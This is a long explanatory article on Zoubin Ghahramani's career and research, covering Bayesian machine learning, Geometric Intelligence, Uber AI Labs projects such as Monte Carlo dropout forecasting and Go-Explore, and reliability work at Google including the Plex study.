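# Zoubin Ghahramani's career from Cambridge to Geometric Intelligence, Uber AI Labs and Google DeepMind

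## Learning from little data: Ghahramani's probabilistic work and Geometric Intelligence

Zoubin Ghahramani is a British-Iranian researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn from data. He is a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and professor of information engineering at the University of Cambridge. He completed a doctorate at MIT in 1995, with a thesis on how the brain combines sensation and movement, then was a postdoctoral fellow in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. From 1998 to 2005 he was on the faculty of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. He already held his Cambridge chair when the Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2015.

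In 2014 Ghahramani co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a New York startup that promised machine learning systems that needed less data than its rivals' systems. Uber bought it two years later, and he became Uber's chief scientist before moving to Google in 2020. Much of his research is about what a machine should conclude from inconclusive data, and how confident it should be.

### Probabilistic machine learning

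Probabilistic machine learning means building systems that represent what they do not know as probabilities and update these as data arrive. The standard short account is Ghahramani's 2015 review in *Nature*, *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*. On this view, learning means inferring plausible models to explain observed data. Many models usually fit the same data, so a system should consider several and weight each by its probability. Uncertainty arises at different levels. The data may be imprecise, as in a photograph with blurred pixels. A finite set of examples never exactly determines a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The form of the model is also uncertain, including whether a straight line will do or the problem needs a neural network, and if so, with how many layers.

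The mathematics needs only two rules. The sum rule gives the probability of x by adding up its joint probability with every possible value of y: P(x) = Σ P(x, y). The product rule splits a joint probability in two: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), where the bar means "given". Bayes' rule follows from these. Write D for the observed data, θ for the parameters and m for the class of models under consideration, and it becomes a rule for learning:

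P(θ | D, m) = P(θ | m) × P(D | θ, m) / P(D | m)

P(θ | m) is the prior, the probability of a parameter setting before any data come in. P(D | θ, m) is the likelihood, which measures how well that setting predicts the data. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior, which becomes the prior when new data arrive. Revising probabilities in this way is called Bayesian inference.

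MIT Technology Review's 2015 profile of the company's founders, *Can This Man Make AI More Human?*, used the example of an ostrich to explain Ghahramani's approach. Early AI programs stored facts such as "birds fly" as logical rules, so programmers had to add exceptions for penguins, caged birds and birds with broken wings. A probabilistic system starts with a high probability that any given bird flies and adjusts it in light of other evidence.

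Suppose, for illustration, that a bird flies with probability 0.95, which gives odds of 19 to 1, and that an adult weight above 200 pounds has probability 0.00001 among flying birds and 0.05 among flightless ones. Under Bayes' rule, learning that an adult bird weighs more than 200 pounds multiplies the odds that it flies by the ratio of those two probabilities, 0.0002. The odds fall to 0.0038, or a probability of about 0.4 percent. The bird's weight is enough to reverse a strong belief that it flies, without a hand-written rule about ostriches.

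It could do so only because the system already had figures for how much birds of each kind weigh. Someone had to supply these, or the system had to learn them from earlier data. Bayesian inference can draw a lot from a single observation, but how much depends on the prior knowledge, and much of the later argument about "learning from little data" concerns where that knowledge comes from.

Evidence also compounds, as Ghahramani shows with the example of a rare disease that a patient has with probability 0.000011. A symptom that is 80 times more common among the sick raises this to 0.00088, and a genetic marker on its own raises it to 0.00079. The patient is almost certainly healthy in either case, but having both the symptom and the marker raises the probability to 0.06, high enough for a doctor to order a test.

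A Bayesian system averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighting each by its posterior probability, rather than predicting from the best setting alone. With only ten data points, many settings fit well, and the best one probably fits best because of some quirk in those points. Averaging guards against this failure, which is called overfitting.

The other consequence is a way to choose between models. In a lecture at Oxford, Ghahramani (2017) imagined two biologists who disagree about which molecule regulates a set of genes. One has a model with 17 free parameters and the other a model with three. If both tune their parameters, the larger model will fit better, whoever is right. Bayesian comparison instead uses P(D | m), the probability of the data under each model, averaged over all the parameter settings its prior allows. Most settings of a very flexible model fit badly, so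 the extra 14 parameters lower this average unless they improve the fit enough to make up for it. The preference for simpler models follows from the averaging, with no separate penalty.

All this takes a lot of computation. The averages are sums or integrals over every unknown in the model, and for many models there is no fast way to calculate them exactly. Ghahramani had built part of his reputation on variational methods, which replace the integral with an easier optimisation problem and accept an approximate answer. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, usually avoids the integral by searching for one good setting of the parameters. In the Nature review, Ghahramani acknowledged that the recent successes in speech and image recognition had come from networks that did not explicitly represent uncertainty about their parameters. He made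 his case for probabilistic methods on other problems, where a decision depends on how uncertain one is.

Ghahramani argued that the question would remain even with bigger data sets, because many of them are large collections of small data sets. A hospital may hold millions of records but have little data about any one patient. He proposed building a model for each person and linking the models in a hierarchy, so that each could borrow information from similar people.

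### Calibration and data efficiency

At Oxford, Ghahramani used the example of a self-driving car to explain why probabilities mattered even though neural networks without them were winning the benchmarks. When the car's software put the probability of a pedestrian ahead at 0.1, he wanted a pedestrian to be there in about one in ten such cases, so that the car could act on the figure. This match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right is called calibration. Ghahramani was less concerned that neural networks made mistakes than that they made them confidently. Researchers had constructed images that led a network to a wrong answer with high confidence, and confidence figures that unreliable are no basis for a medical system or a self-driving car.

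Data efficiency is a separate property that describes how few examples a system needs to reach a given level of performance. A common benchmark is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. In an essay on learning from small parts of MNIST, Michael Nielsen remarks that people generalise quickly after seeing a few examples of a digit.

A system can be data-efficient without being well calibrated, and vice versa. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A classifier that reaches 90 percent accuracy from twenty examples, but attaches 99 percent confidence to every answer, is data-efficient and badly calibrated. Ghahramani listed the two as separate weaknesses of deep learning in the Oxford lecture.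 Bayesian inference addresses both, which may be why people conflate them. The prior lets a system learn more from few examples, and the averaging keeps its confidence low while the examples are few. Geometric Intelligence promoted itself on data efficiency, while Ghahramani put more emphasis on calibration both before and after his time there.

### The company and its argument

Ghahramani founded Geometric Intelligence with the psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley and the neuroscientist Douglas Bemis. Marcus ran it while on leave from New York University. He and Ghahramani had overlapped as graduate students at MIT, where Marcus worked with the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker on how children learn verbs. Marcus searched thousands of recordings of children's speech for errors such as "breaked" and "goed", and took them as evidence that children learn a rule for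 the past tense and memorise the exceptions. He disagreed with researchers who thought a large enough neural network would learn the past tense, and eventually everything else, from examples alone. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that the mind learns from examples but also forms rules and reasons with them.

The company argued that deep learning needs very many examples, and that language and driving are full of rare cases for which so many examples will never exist. It said that a hybrid system, which combines a neural network or other statistical learner with explicit rules, needs fewer examples. It concluded that hybrids would outperform deep learning wherever data are scarce.

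Both founders said that deep learning needs a great deal of data. Marcus saw this as a sign that the field had taken a wrong turn. Ghahramani called neural networks "very data hungry" but added that, given how many parameters they have, it was surprising how little data they needed.

The claim about rare cases was mostly Marcus's. In an interview, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions in Artificial Intelligence?* (Marcus, 2016), his first example was language. There are infinitely many possible sentences, and transcripts of speech are easy to get, but a linguist has to write out the meaning of each sentence. He doubted that anyone would ever collect enough sentences paired with their meanings. He also said that driverless cars did well in clear weather in Palo Alto but badly in snow, and that a car might fail to recognise a parade as a crowd of people. Machine learning works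 well when the world resembles the training data, but there is no guarantee that it will when the world differs. In a talk published as Hampshire College's *Artificial General Intelligence*, he called this a "Long Tail Problem" and gave the example of a captioning program that could describe children playing Frisbee but mistook a street sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator full of food.

In his version of the argument, Ghahramani told MIT Technology Review that in robotics "having experiences is expensive", and that nobody can give a robot a data set of a million falls, or a car a million accidents. Marcus made the same point, observing that a program learning an Atari game could replay it endlessly without consequences, whereas a household robot must not put the cat in the dishwasher even once. This expense is a different obstacle from the rarity of some situations. An engineer can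 avoid some of the expense by letting the robot fall over in a simulator, but a simulator helps less with a situation that nobody thought to simulate.

The hybrid claim was also Marcus's, and he based it on how children learn. His two-year-old son had read the number 11 as "onety-one", having worked out from words like "thirty-three" and "seventy-seven" how number words are formed. A couple of examples had been enough for him to learn a rule that covers dozens of cases, but the rule was wrong about 11. Ghahramani's mathematics could help with such errors, since a probabilistic system can assign a rule less than full confidence and drop it when the evidence goes against it. It is uncertain whether the company's software combined the two ideas in this way. Marcus hinted at a mixture of techniques, some of them compatible with deep learning, but would not say more for fear that Google would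 profit from it.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion that hybrids do best where data are scarce also assumes that nobody finds another way to make up for the shortage. One such way is to train a network on a related task where data are plentiful and reuse what it has learned, which engineers were already doing with image classifiers.

### What the company showed

Geometric Intelligence disclosed little that outsiders could test. Marcus told MIT Technology Review that his team had tried its algorithms on tasks at which deep learning excels and found them significantly better in several cases. The profile doesn't give the tasks, the accuracy reached or the networks used for comparison, and the claim means little without them. At the time of its sale, the company said it had patent-pending techniques that learn "more efficiently from less data" (Daily Research News Online, *Uber Buys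 Geometric Intelligence, Sets Up AI Unit*, 2016). On the day of the announcement, the founders and their thirteen researchers would still say little about what the technology looked like, according to Metz's *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company* (2016).

So the better evidence for the general idea comes from rivals who published their methods. In December 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum described software that recognises a handwritten character about as accurately as a person does after seeing it once. According to MIT Technology Review's *This AI Algorithm Learns Simple Tasks as Fast as We Do* (2015), deep learning systems of the time needed many thousands of examples. The software represents each character as a small program, a sequence of strokes by an imaginary pen, and uses probabilistic inference to find the strokes that best explain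 the image. Lake and his colleagues then had people and the software draw new versions of a character from one example, and fewer than a quarter of the judges could tell which were which. Hinton called the study "a beautiful paper" and thought such methods could be compatible with deep learning. Marcus doubted that the mind works in quite that way, but took the result as proof that faster learning was possible.

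It proved this for handwriting. The researchers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes, which played the same role as the weight figures in the ostrich example. Nobody knew how to write down the equivalent knowledge for a conversation or a street in Manhattan.

A test on distorted letters supports the same conclusion. Dileep George and colleagues built a model that breaks letters into contours and intersections, and gave it five training examples per character. It solved 66.6 percent of reCAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, compared with 87.4 percent for people, Axios reports in *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. Other deep learning approaches scored higher, but used far more data. George's team answered that their model was more robust because it modelled the actual shapes of letters. Still, anyone who could get the extra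 data and cared mainly about the score had no reason to switch.

### The argument after large language models

Pretraining changed the debate by offering a way round the shortage of data. Developers first train one very large network on general data, then adapt it to particular tasks with few examples. *Small data is also crucial for machine learning*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes an early case. Researchers in Bangalore took a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and used 45 training examples to teach it to find kidneys in ultrasound images. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, can often do an unfamiliar task with no further training if a user puts three or four worked examples into the prompt.

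Deep learning therefore often no longer needs very many examples to learn a single new task, but the system as a whole still does, and the amount of training data has grown. In *More learning, less data*, the machine learning researcher Albert Gu writes that a foundation model, the general network on which others build, takes tremendous amounts of data, and that developers are running out of new sources. A child of three has heard some tens of millions of words, while developers train large language models on trillions. Marcus's contrast between how children and machines learn still holds, but it is now much less convincing as a forecast of which machines would work.

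In Bayesian terms, one might say that pretraining supplies the prior. The 45 ultrasound images are enough because the network already has relevant knowledge, just as one fact about weight was enough for the ostrich. The network gets that knowledge from a million photographs, whereas Lake and his colleagues wrote it into their model by hand. The comparison is loose because an ordinary network ends up with a single setting of its parameters rather than a distribution over them. Still, Ghahramani's hierarchical models of patients already borrowed from plentiful related data, which is partly why his side of the company's argument has held up better than Marcus's.

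The premise about rare cases held up worst in language, the field where Marcus pressed it hardest. In 2016 he thought AI was nowhere near being able to summarise an article in a way a user would trust. Language models now summarise articles, answer questions about long documents and write working software. They learned a great deal about meaning by predicting raw text, without anyone having to label the meaning of every sentence, a possibility that the argument from expensive labels did not account for. Progress in driving has been slower. In an interview in O'Reilly's edition of *Architects of Intelligence*, Marcus doubted that more data alone would give the accuracy needed in Manhattan, and pointed out that 99.99 percent would be much worse than human drivers. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they rely on detailed maps and simulation as well as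 recorded driving, so they don't show whether data alone would have been enough.

Hybrids have had successes, though for a reason the company did not give. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that derives consequences by fixed geometrical rules. Envisioning's glossary entry *AlphaGeometry* explains that the model proposes an extra point, line or circle, the engine tries to complete the proof, and the two repeat this until they succeed or run out of attempts. Human-written examples were scarce, which is where Marcus expected hybrids to win, but the developers used the rules to help generate 100 million synthetic theorems and proofs rather than to reduce the need for data. The advantage did not last long, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 with language models that worked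 in ordinary language, with no geometry engine.

Marcus has not withdrawn his view. After leaving the company, he argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning must be supplemented by other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities. Asked about language models at the World Science Festival, he replied that more data would always make them better but would never be enough. This is consistent with what he said in 2016. It is also hard to test, because it allows for any amount of progress short of artificial general intelligence.

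Marcus's latest case is largely financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that training is extremely expensive and getting more so, citing a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop, and that competition leaves little room for profit. He adds that language models remain unreliable and, even if they are improving, may not improve fast enough to justify the investment. Even if the financial argument is right, it does not show that a hybrid would need less data. The complaint about reliability is closer to the original dispute, and closer still to Ghahramani's worry about confident mistakes. Marcus supports it with studies in which companies saw no return on their AI spending, but this is indirect evidence at best, because a company can fail to profit from a reliable tool.

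In the 2016 interview Marcus also said that if AI systems were much better in ten years but still not trustworthy, people might give up on the field, as they had before. Ten years later, people still argue about how far to trust the systems, but they have not given up, and Marcus now estimates that trillions are being invested in the field.

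## Research inside Uber: the acquisition, AI Labs and the chief scientist post

On 5 December 2016 Uber announced that it had bought Geometric Intelligence for an undisclosed sum and was setting up a research unit, Uber AI Labs, around the startup's fifteen staff. Marcus became the unit's director. Ghahramani also joined Uber but remained based in Cambridge.

In *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of*, Marinova (2016) described the deal much like an acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. She wrote that the startup had reportedly never published research or offered a product, and that its value was in its people. The founders did have patent-pending techniques to sell, and because the price was secret, outsiders can't tell how much of it was for those. Later events suggest that Uber mostly wanted the researchers. It took on all of them, and the best-known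 papers from AI Labs grew out of specialities that people such as Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, both experts in evolutionary algorithms, had brought with them.

Jeff Holden, Uber's chief product officer, gave a technical reason for having such a lab. When the neuroscientist Peter Dayan joined it, Holden said Dayan would work on "some of the most challenging real-world machine intelligence problems". Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher outside the company, thought Uber was also concerned with its reputation. He told Wired that Uber was "reinventing" itself as an AI company and wanted to join the ranks of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. Both could be true, but a lab that exists partly for a company's image is at risk when the company wants to change that image.

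### From Marcus to Ghahramani

Marcus ran AI Labs for three months. On 8 March 2017 he wrote on Facebook that he was stepping down and would stay on as a special adviser, according to Reuters' *Head of Uber's Artificial Intelligence Labs Steps Down After Four Months* (2017). He was moving back to New York. Uber named Ghahramani its chief scientist on 14 March, as Marinova reported that week in *Uber Just Promoted This Machine Learning Expert to Its Chief Scientist Role* (2017). Accounts that date the appointment to 2016 or December 2017 are wrong.

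Axios called the post a new role. It was broader than the one Marcus had left, because Ghahramani would lead machine learning strategy across the company as well as oversee AI Labs. He moved to San Francisco and took leave from his chair, according to the University of Cambridge's *New role for Cambridge AI and machine learning expert*.

In Uber's announcement, Ghahramani wrote that researchers would want to work there because other large technology companies deal mostly with information, whereas Uber's problems "center around the real physical world, which is complex and difficult to predict". Its engineers had to get cars through traffic, anticipate what riders and drivers would do, and eventually model entire cities. He added that Uber had plenty of data and computing power, and work for people who wanted quick results as well as those with longer-term interests. He described his own probabilistic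 methods as "clearly useful for this", but said the lab would also hire people who worked on deep learning, robotics and language.

He was recruiting when he wrote this and, unsurprisingly, mentioned no drawbacks. Still, his case is specific enough to compare with what researchers at Uber produced.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Of Ghahramani's methods, the one best suited to Uber's problems came from work he had done before he joined. It addressed his worry about confident mistakes, which arise partly because a standard neural network does not show how much an answer depends on gaps in the training data. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed how to measure this uncertainty with little computation. Yarin Gal was then Ghahramani's doctoral student at Cambridge.

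Their method builds on dropout, a common guard against overfitting. During training, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units for each example, which stops units from relying too heavily on one another. Engineers normally switch all the units back on once training is over. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave the random switching in place and proceed as follows:

1. Run the new input through the trained network with a random selection of units off, and record the output.
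2. Repeat this T times, with a fresh random selection each time.
3. Use the average of the T outputs as the prediction.
4. Calculate the variance of the outputs and add a constant for the noise in the data itself.

Write ŷₜ for the output of run t, and τ for the precision of the data, which is high when the data contain little noise. The two results are then:

prediction = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − prediction)²

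Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's trips in a small town, and five runs give 100, 104, 96, 102 and 98. They average 100, with a spread (standard deviation) of about 3. For another day, the runs give 100, 130, 70, 115 and 85, which also average 100 but have a spread of about 21. If we ignore noise in the data and assume a bell curve, there is a 95 percent probability that the trips will fall between about 94 and 106 on the first day, and between about 58 and 142 on the second. A manager who saw only the averages would send out the same number of drivers on both days.

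The spread is meaningful because of a mathematical result about training. Computing the full Bayesian average is infeasible for a large network, so Gal and Ghahramani replaced the posterior over its weights, the network's parameters, with a simpler family of distributions in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero. This has the same effect as switching off units. They then looked for the member of this family closest to the true posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. After some approximations, the quantity to minimise was the one engineers already minimise when they train with dropout and a penalty on large weights. Dropout training is therefore a variational method of the kind Ghahramani had long worked on, and each random run is a sample from the approximate posterior. Engineers can apply the method to an already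 trained network without changing it.

One test used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the range of the data, an ordinary dropout network made a senseless prediction with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted poorly, but with a wide margin of uncertainty. In another test, an image of the digit 1 was gradually rotated until the network classified it as a 5 and then a 7. Around the change in classification, the probability the network gave to "5" could be close to 1 in one run and close to 0 in the next. A system that detected this variation could pass the image to a person. On ten standard prediction tasks, the method also assigned higher probability to the true answers than two specialised Bayesian methods did.

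However, the uncertainty estimate depends on the network's design. In the carbon dioxide test, the uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data when the network used one common type of unit, but levelled off with another. Gal and Ghahramani expected this because the two types correspond to different Gaussian processes, but it means the estimate is only as reliable as the underlying model.

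### Forecasting trips

Two years later, Zhu and Laptev applied the method to Uber's daily trips in eight large cities in the United States and Canada (*Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, 2017). Their network used 28 days of trip counts to forecast the next day's count. They trained it on three years of data, tuned it on four months and tested it on the following eight months.

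Zhu and Laptev distinguished three sources of uncertainty. The weights may be wrong because the data are limited, trips vary at random even if the weights are right, and the day being forecast may be unlike any in the training data. They called the third source model misspecification. To capture it, they trained an encoder, a network that compresses the recent past into a short summary, and then applied dropout to both the encoder and the forecasting network. They estimated the random variation separately, from the errors on the four months of tuning data.

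The new model's average error was 5.9 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for repeating the previous day's figure and 9.2 percent for a standard network for sequences. Monte Carlo dropout probably contributed little to this improvement, because the model also had the encoder and information about holidays.

The calibration results are a better test of Ghahramani's idea. A 95 percent interval should contain the true number of trips on 95 percent of days:

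| What the interval included | Share of days inside it |
|---|---|
| Dropout in the forecasting network only | 78.2% |
| Dropout in the encoder as well | 90.6% |
| Dropout in both, plus random variation | 95.2% |

The version of Monte Carlo dropout in the first row left out the noise term in Gal and Ghahramani's formula, so its poor result doesn't show that the method itself fails. The last row is an average of city figures that ranged from 90.5 percent in Chicago, where the intervals were slightly too narrow, to 99.2 percent in Boston, where they were too wide.

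Uber used the intervals to monitor millions of internal metrics for outages, raising an alarm when a value fell outside its interval. An earlier forecasting model without uncertainty estimates had set off many false alarms on holidays, when demand is hard to predict. In a sample of 100 metrics with 17 real anomalies, the new system caught all 17 and raised four false alarms, giving a precision (the share of alarms that are right) of about 81 percent. Across all metrics, precision improved by 4 percent over the previous system. Estimating the uncertainty for each metric took a few hundred runs of the network but less than ten milliseconds.

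Uber's account of this work places both authors in the company's Intelligent Decision Systems team, where Lingxue Zhu was a summer intern, rather than in AI Labs. They cite Gal and Ghahramani's papers, which are his only recorded contribution. The forecasts support his claim that Uber's problems suited probabilistic methods. They are weaker support for having a basic research lab, because a product team did the work using a published method.

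### What AI Labs published

The AI Labs project closest to Ghahramani's own field was Pyro, a programming language for probabilistic models. Bingham, Chen and colleagues (2018) described it in *Pyro* as a way to spare researchers from building each model from scratch. A user writes the model as an ordinary Python program, marks which steps are random, and supplies the data. Pyro then estimates the probable values of the unknowns from the data, mainly by variational inference.

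This convenience makes Pyro somewhat slower than PyTorch, the deep learning software underneath it. One training step for a small network took 6.8 milliseconds in Pyro and 3.8 in PyTorch. For a network with five times as many units per layer, the times were 10.1 and 7.7, so the relative slowdown shrinks as models grow. The team also rebuilt a published model of Bach chorales, matched its results, and improved on them slightly with a few more lines of code. Ghahramani did not co-write the Pyro paper, but its first sentence cites his *Nature* review. He did co-write a paper on Turing, another probabilistic programming language, that came out the same year.

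The lab's other well-known results concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. They began with about 1,000 networks with random weights and let each play the game. To form the next generation, they copied the highest scorers with small random changes to the weights and kept the best network unchanged. Deep learning normally relies on gradients, which show which way to adjust each weight. Many researchers had assumed that a simple genetic algorithm would fail on networks this large, with over four million weights.

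The genetic algorithm did about as well as the standard methods on Atari games. It had the best score on three of 13 games, as did DQN, the method that had made Atari a benchmark for deep learning. Training took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with seven to ten days for DQN. Stanley and Clune, who led the work, had come from a startup that promised learning from less data, but their genetic algorithm used a billion frames of play, while DQN used 200 million. Random search beat DQN on three games, which suggests that some of the games were easier than people had thought. The genetic algorithm did less well at teaching a simulated humanoid to walk, taking about 15 times as long as a rival method for a slightly worse result.

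*Go-Explore* (2019) tackled games in which rewards are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of precise moves between one reward and the next. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues suspected that existing programs did badly because they forgot promising places they had reached, or failed to get back to them before trying something new. Their program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, treating screens that look alike when shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels as the same situation. It picks one, restores the game to that exact point, makes random moves from there and adds anything new to the archive. Once it has found good routes through the game, a second phase trains a neural network to follow them even when the game varies unpredictably.

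The trained networks averaged 43,763 points, against about 11,500 for the best earlier method and 34,900 for human experts. With some information about the game, such as the character's position and the room number, the average rose to 666,474. In Pitfall, where rewards are rarer, the program found no rewards without such information and averaged 59,494 points with it. These comparisons favour Go-Explore, because most earlier programs were trained with randomness throughout and could not return the game to a saved state.

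The same shortcut limits what the method can do outside games. The team illustrated this with a busy highway. In a simulator where the same cars always pass at the same moments, the program will find a way to run across. Later training cannot make that route safe in real traffic, and the program may never have kept the longer route over a bridge. The streets where Uber operated were similarly hard to predict, which was the reason Ghahramani had given for doing research at the company. Go-Explore could still help with robots that learn in simulation first. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, April 2020) reported success on a simulated task of picking up and placing objects. The improved program also beat human scores on every Atari game that learning algorithms had previously failed to solve.

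Ghahramani wrote none of these three papers from 2017 to 2019, but the neuroevolution team thanked him for suggestions and the Go-Explore team thanked him for discussions. He mainly ran and staffed the lab, and his recruits included Dayan, with whom he had worked at the Gatsby Unit.

It was a joke, but none of the three papers used Uber's data either. The experiments used digits, chorales and video games, and a laboratory without a transport business could have run them. Computing power was also limited, which Such and colleagues gave as their reason for testing only 13 games. Ghahramani was right that talented people could do original research at Uber, but on this evidence they did not need Uber's problems to do it.

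### The closure

In April 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic kept people at home, Uber's rides business fell 80 percent from a year earlier. The company cut 3,700 jobs on 6 May and another 3,000 on 18 May, together about a quarter of its workforce. In the second round, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi wound down AI Labs, citing cost cuts and an "increased focus on core", meaning rides and deliveries.

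The pandemic explains the timing of the decision but probably wasn't its only cause. Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019 and had already dismissed more than 1,000 people in rounds of cuts that began that July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber is reducing its workforce by 14% and signals more cuts* (2020). Abril (2020), in *Uber's new plan*, quotes one analyst who thought the company had arguably needed such cuts before the pandemic, and another who did not expect it to reverse them afterwards.

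Khosrowshahi kept the self-driving unit, which was separate from AI Labs and had lost $499 million in 2019. He called autonomous vehicles "a long-term investment", though Uber sold that unit too in December 2020. Self-driving cars had an obvious place in Uber's business if they worked, while it was harder to see how the company would benefit from AI Labs' work on the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

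The closure doesn't refute Ghahramani's case, because he had argued that Uber was a good place to do research, not that the company would always pay for it. But his argument left out why Uber would fund basic research and publish the results for everyone, including competitors. Hard problems and plentiful data aren't enough reason by themselves, though they do give a company reason to employ people who can apply machine learning, as Zhu and Laptev did. A profitable company might have kept the lab anyway, but Uber had never been profitable. Without figures for what AI Labs cost and what it saved, nobody outside the company can say whether closing it was a mistake.

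Its researchers soon found work elsewhere. Clune left for OpenAI in 2020, and Stanley followed in June to lead a team on open-endedness, the study of algorithms that keep producing new things without a fixed goal. Ghahramani announced his departure on 1 September. Yuan reported for the AI news site Synced that Ghahramani then joined the leadership of Google Brain.

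## Reliability and release at Google Brain and Google DeepMind

Ghahramani joined Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group, in September 2020 as a senior research director, four months after Uber closed AI Labs. He became a vice president in 2021 and led the group until April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind, its London laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. He has been a vice president of research there since the merger.

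Unlike Uber, Google was profitable, so it could fund basic research for years at a time. It was also building conversational language models. Ghahramani had long asked how far to trust a machine's answers, and at Google this became a question of whether to let the public use the models.

### From calibration to reliability

Calibration alone doesn't make a model ready for use. Users will give it inputs unlike its training data, and it may be poorly calibrated on those. Somebody also has to decide what happens when the model's confidence is low.

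Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plex*, used the word "reliability" for this broader requirement, and defined it as the ability to work consistently across real-world settings. Ghahramani is one of the paper's 26 authors, as is Yarin Gal, his co-author on Monte Carlo dropout. They took the term from reliability engineering, which deals with risk assessment and fault tolerance in machines generally. They wanted one model to meet three requirements without special tuning for each job, and devised ten types of task to test it:

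| Requirement | What the tasks measured |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration; passing doubtful cases to a person; detecting inputs that fit no known category; matching the disagreement among human labellers |
| Robust generalisation | Accuracy on familiar data; on altered inputs, such as drawings of dogs after training on photographs; on a subgroup, such as terriers |
| Adaptation | Choosing which examples to have labelled; learning from a few examples; judging uncertainty after only a few examples |

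Calibration is one item in the table, and the team measured it in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90 percent confidence to 60 of its answers and gets 48 of those right, which is 80 percent. It gives 60 percent confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60 percent. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percent.

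The forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning would have an error of zero on this measure. The other measure, calibration AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The forecaster scores 50 percent on it, no better than chance, because giving every day the same figure does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

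That ranking matters when a system can pass requests to a person. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 requests right and may pass ten of them to a person who always answers correctly. If it picks the ten at random, about two will be requests it would have got wrong, and the total rises to about 82. If it picks the ten it is least confident about, and those include eight of its mistakes, the total rises to 88. The model's own answers are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second its confidence is used to find the likely mistakes.

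For language, the team tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, spot toxic comments, and sort requests to a chatbot. They built a data set of more than 50,000 chatbot requests for the third task. Given "I want to order dinner using Uber Eats", the model should identify food delivery, Uber and an order. Some requests concerned services the chatbot did not offer, and a reliable model should detect these rather than assign them to the nearest category. A model can fail this test even if it is well calibrated on the requests it was built for.

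### What the Plex tests found

Plex extends two pretrained networks, one for images and one for text. The team tried models with up to a billion parameters on 40 data sets, using 14 to adapt the models and 26 to test them on data unlike their training data.

One addition, BatchEnsemble, imitates an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well because their members' predictions tend to differ where there is little training data, but training several large networks takes a lot of computation. BatchEnsemble needs less because its members share most of their weights, and each has only a small set of its own. Another addition, used in the text model, replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process so that uncertainty grows as an input gets further from the training data, which had not always happened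 with Monte Carlo dropout.

Plex roughly halved the average calibration error on familiar images, where the error was already low. On unfamiliar images it cut the error by about three percentage points, and the text model improved by a similar amount on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Plex set new records on many of the 40 data sets, often beating systems designed for a single task. The final models didn't use dropout, though Monte Carlo dropout, which the team ran for comparison, did best at spotting toxic comments.

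More surprisingly, Tran and colleagues found that bigger models were more reliable overall, although classical theory suggests that a bigger network will overfit and become overconfident. A single larger network also tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones that needed about the same computation. Across the image models, the loss on the pretraining data, a measure of how poorly a network fits them, predicted the overall reliability score almost perfectly, with an absolute correlation of 0.98. For the uncertainty tasks alone, the figure was 0.76. Calibration was the main exception to the general pattern, because a model can become more accurate without getting better at estimating when it is wrong.

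In the text experiments, the choice of method affected uncertainty more than size did. The medium Plex model, with about 250 million parameters, did better on average than an unmodified network with about 880 million. This supports Ghahramani's long-standing view that uncertainty needs separate attention, although Plex also gives scale a bigger role than his earlier work did.

The team also increased the pretraining set from 300 million to 4 billion images, which raised accuracy after ten examples of each new category from 73.0 to 74.6 percent at the same number of training steps. Geometric Intelligence had hoped to learn from few examples without such large collections. Reliability tended to be lower on aerial images and slides of cancer tissue, which look little like the photographs in the pretraining set, so a hospital could not assume that a model's good average score applied to its own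 slides.

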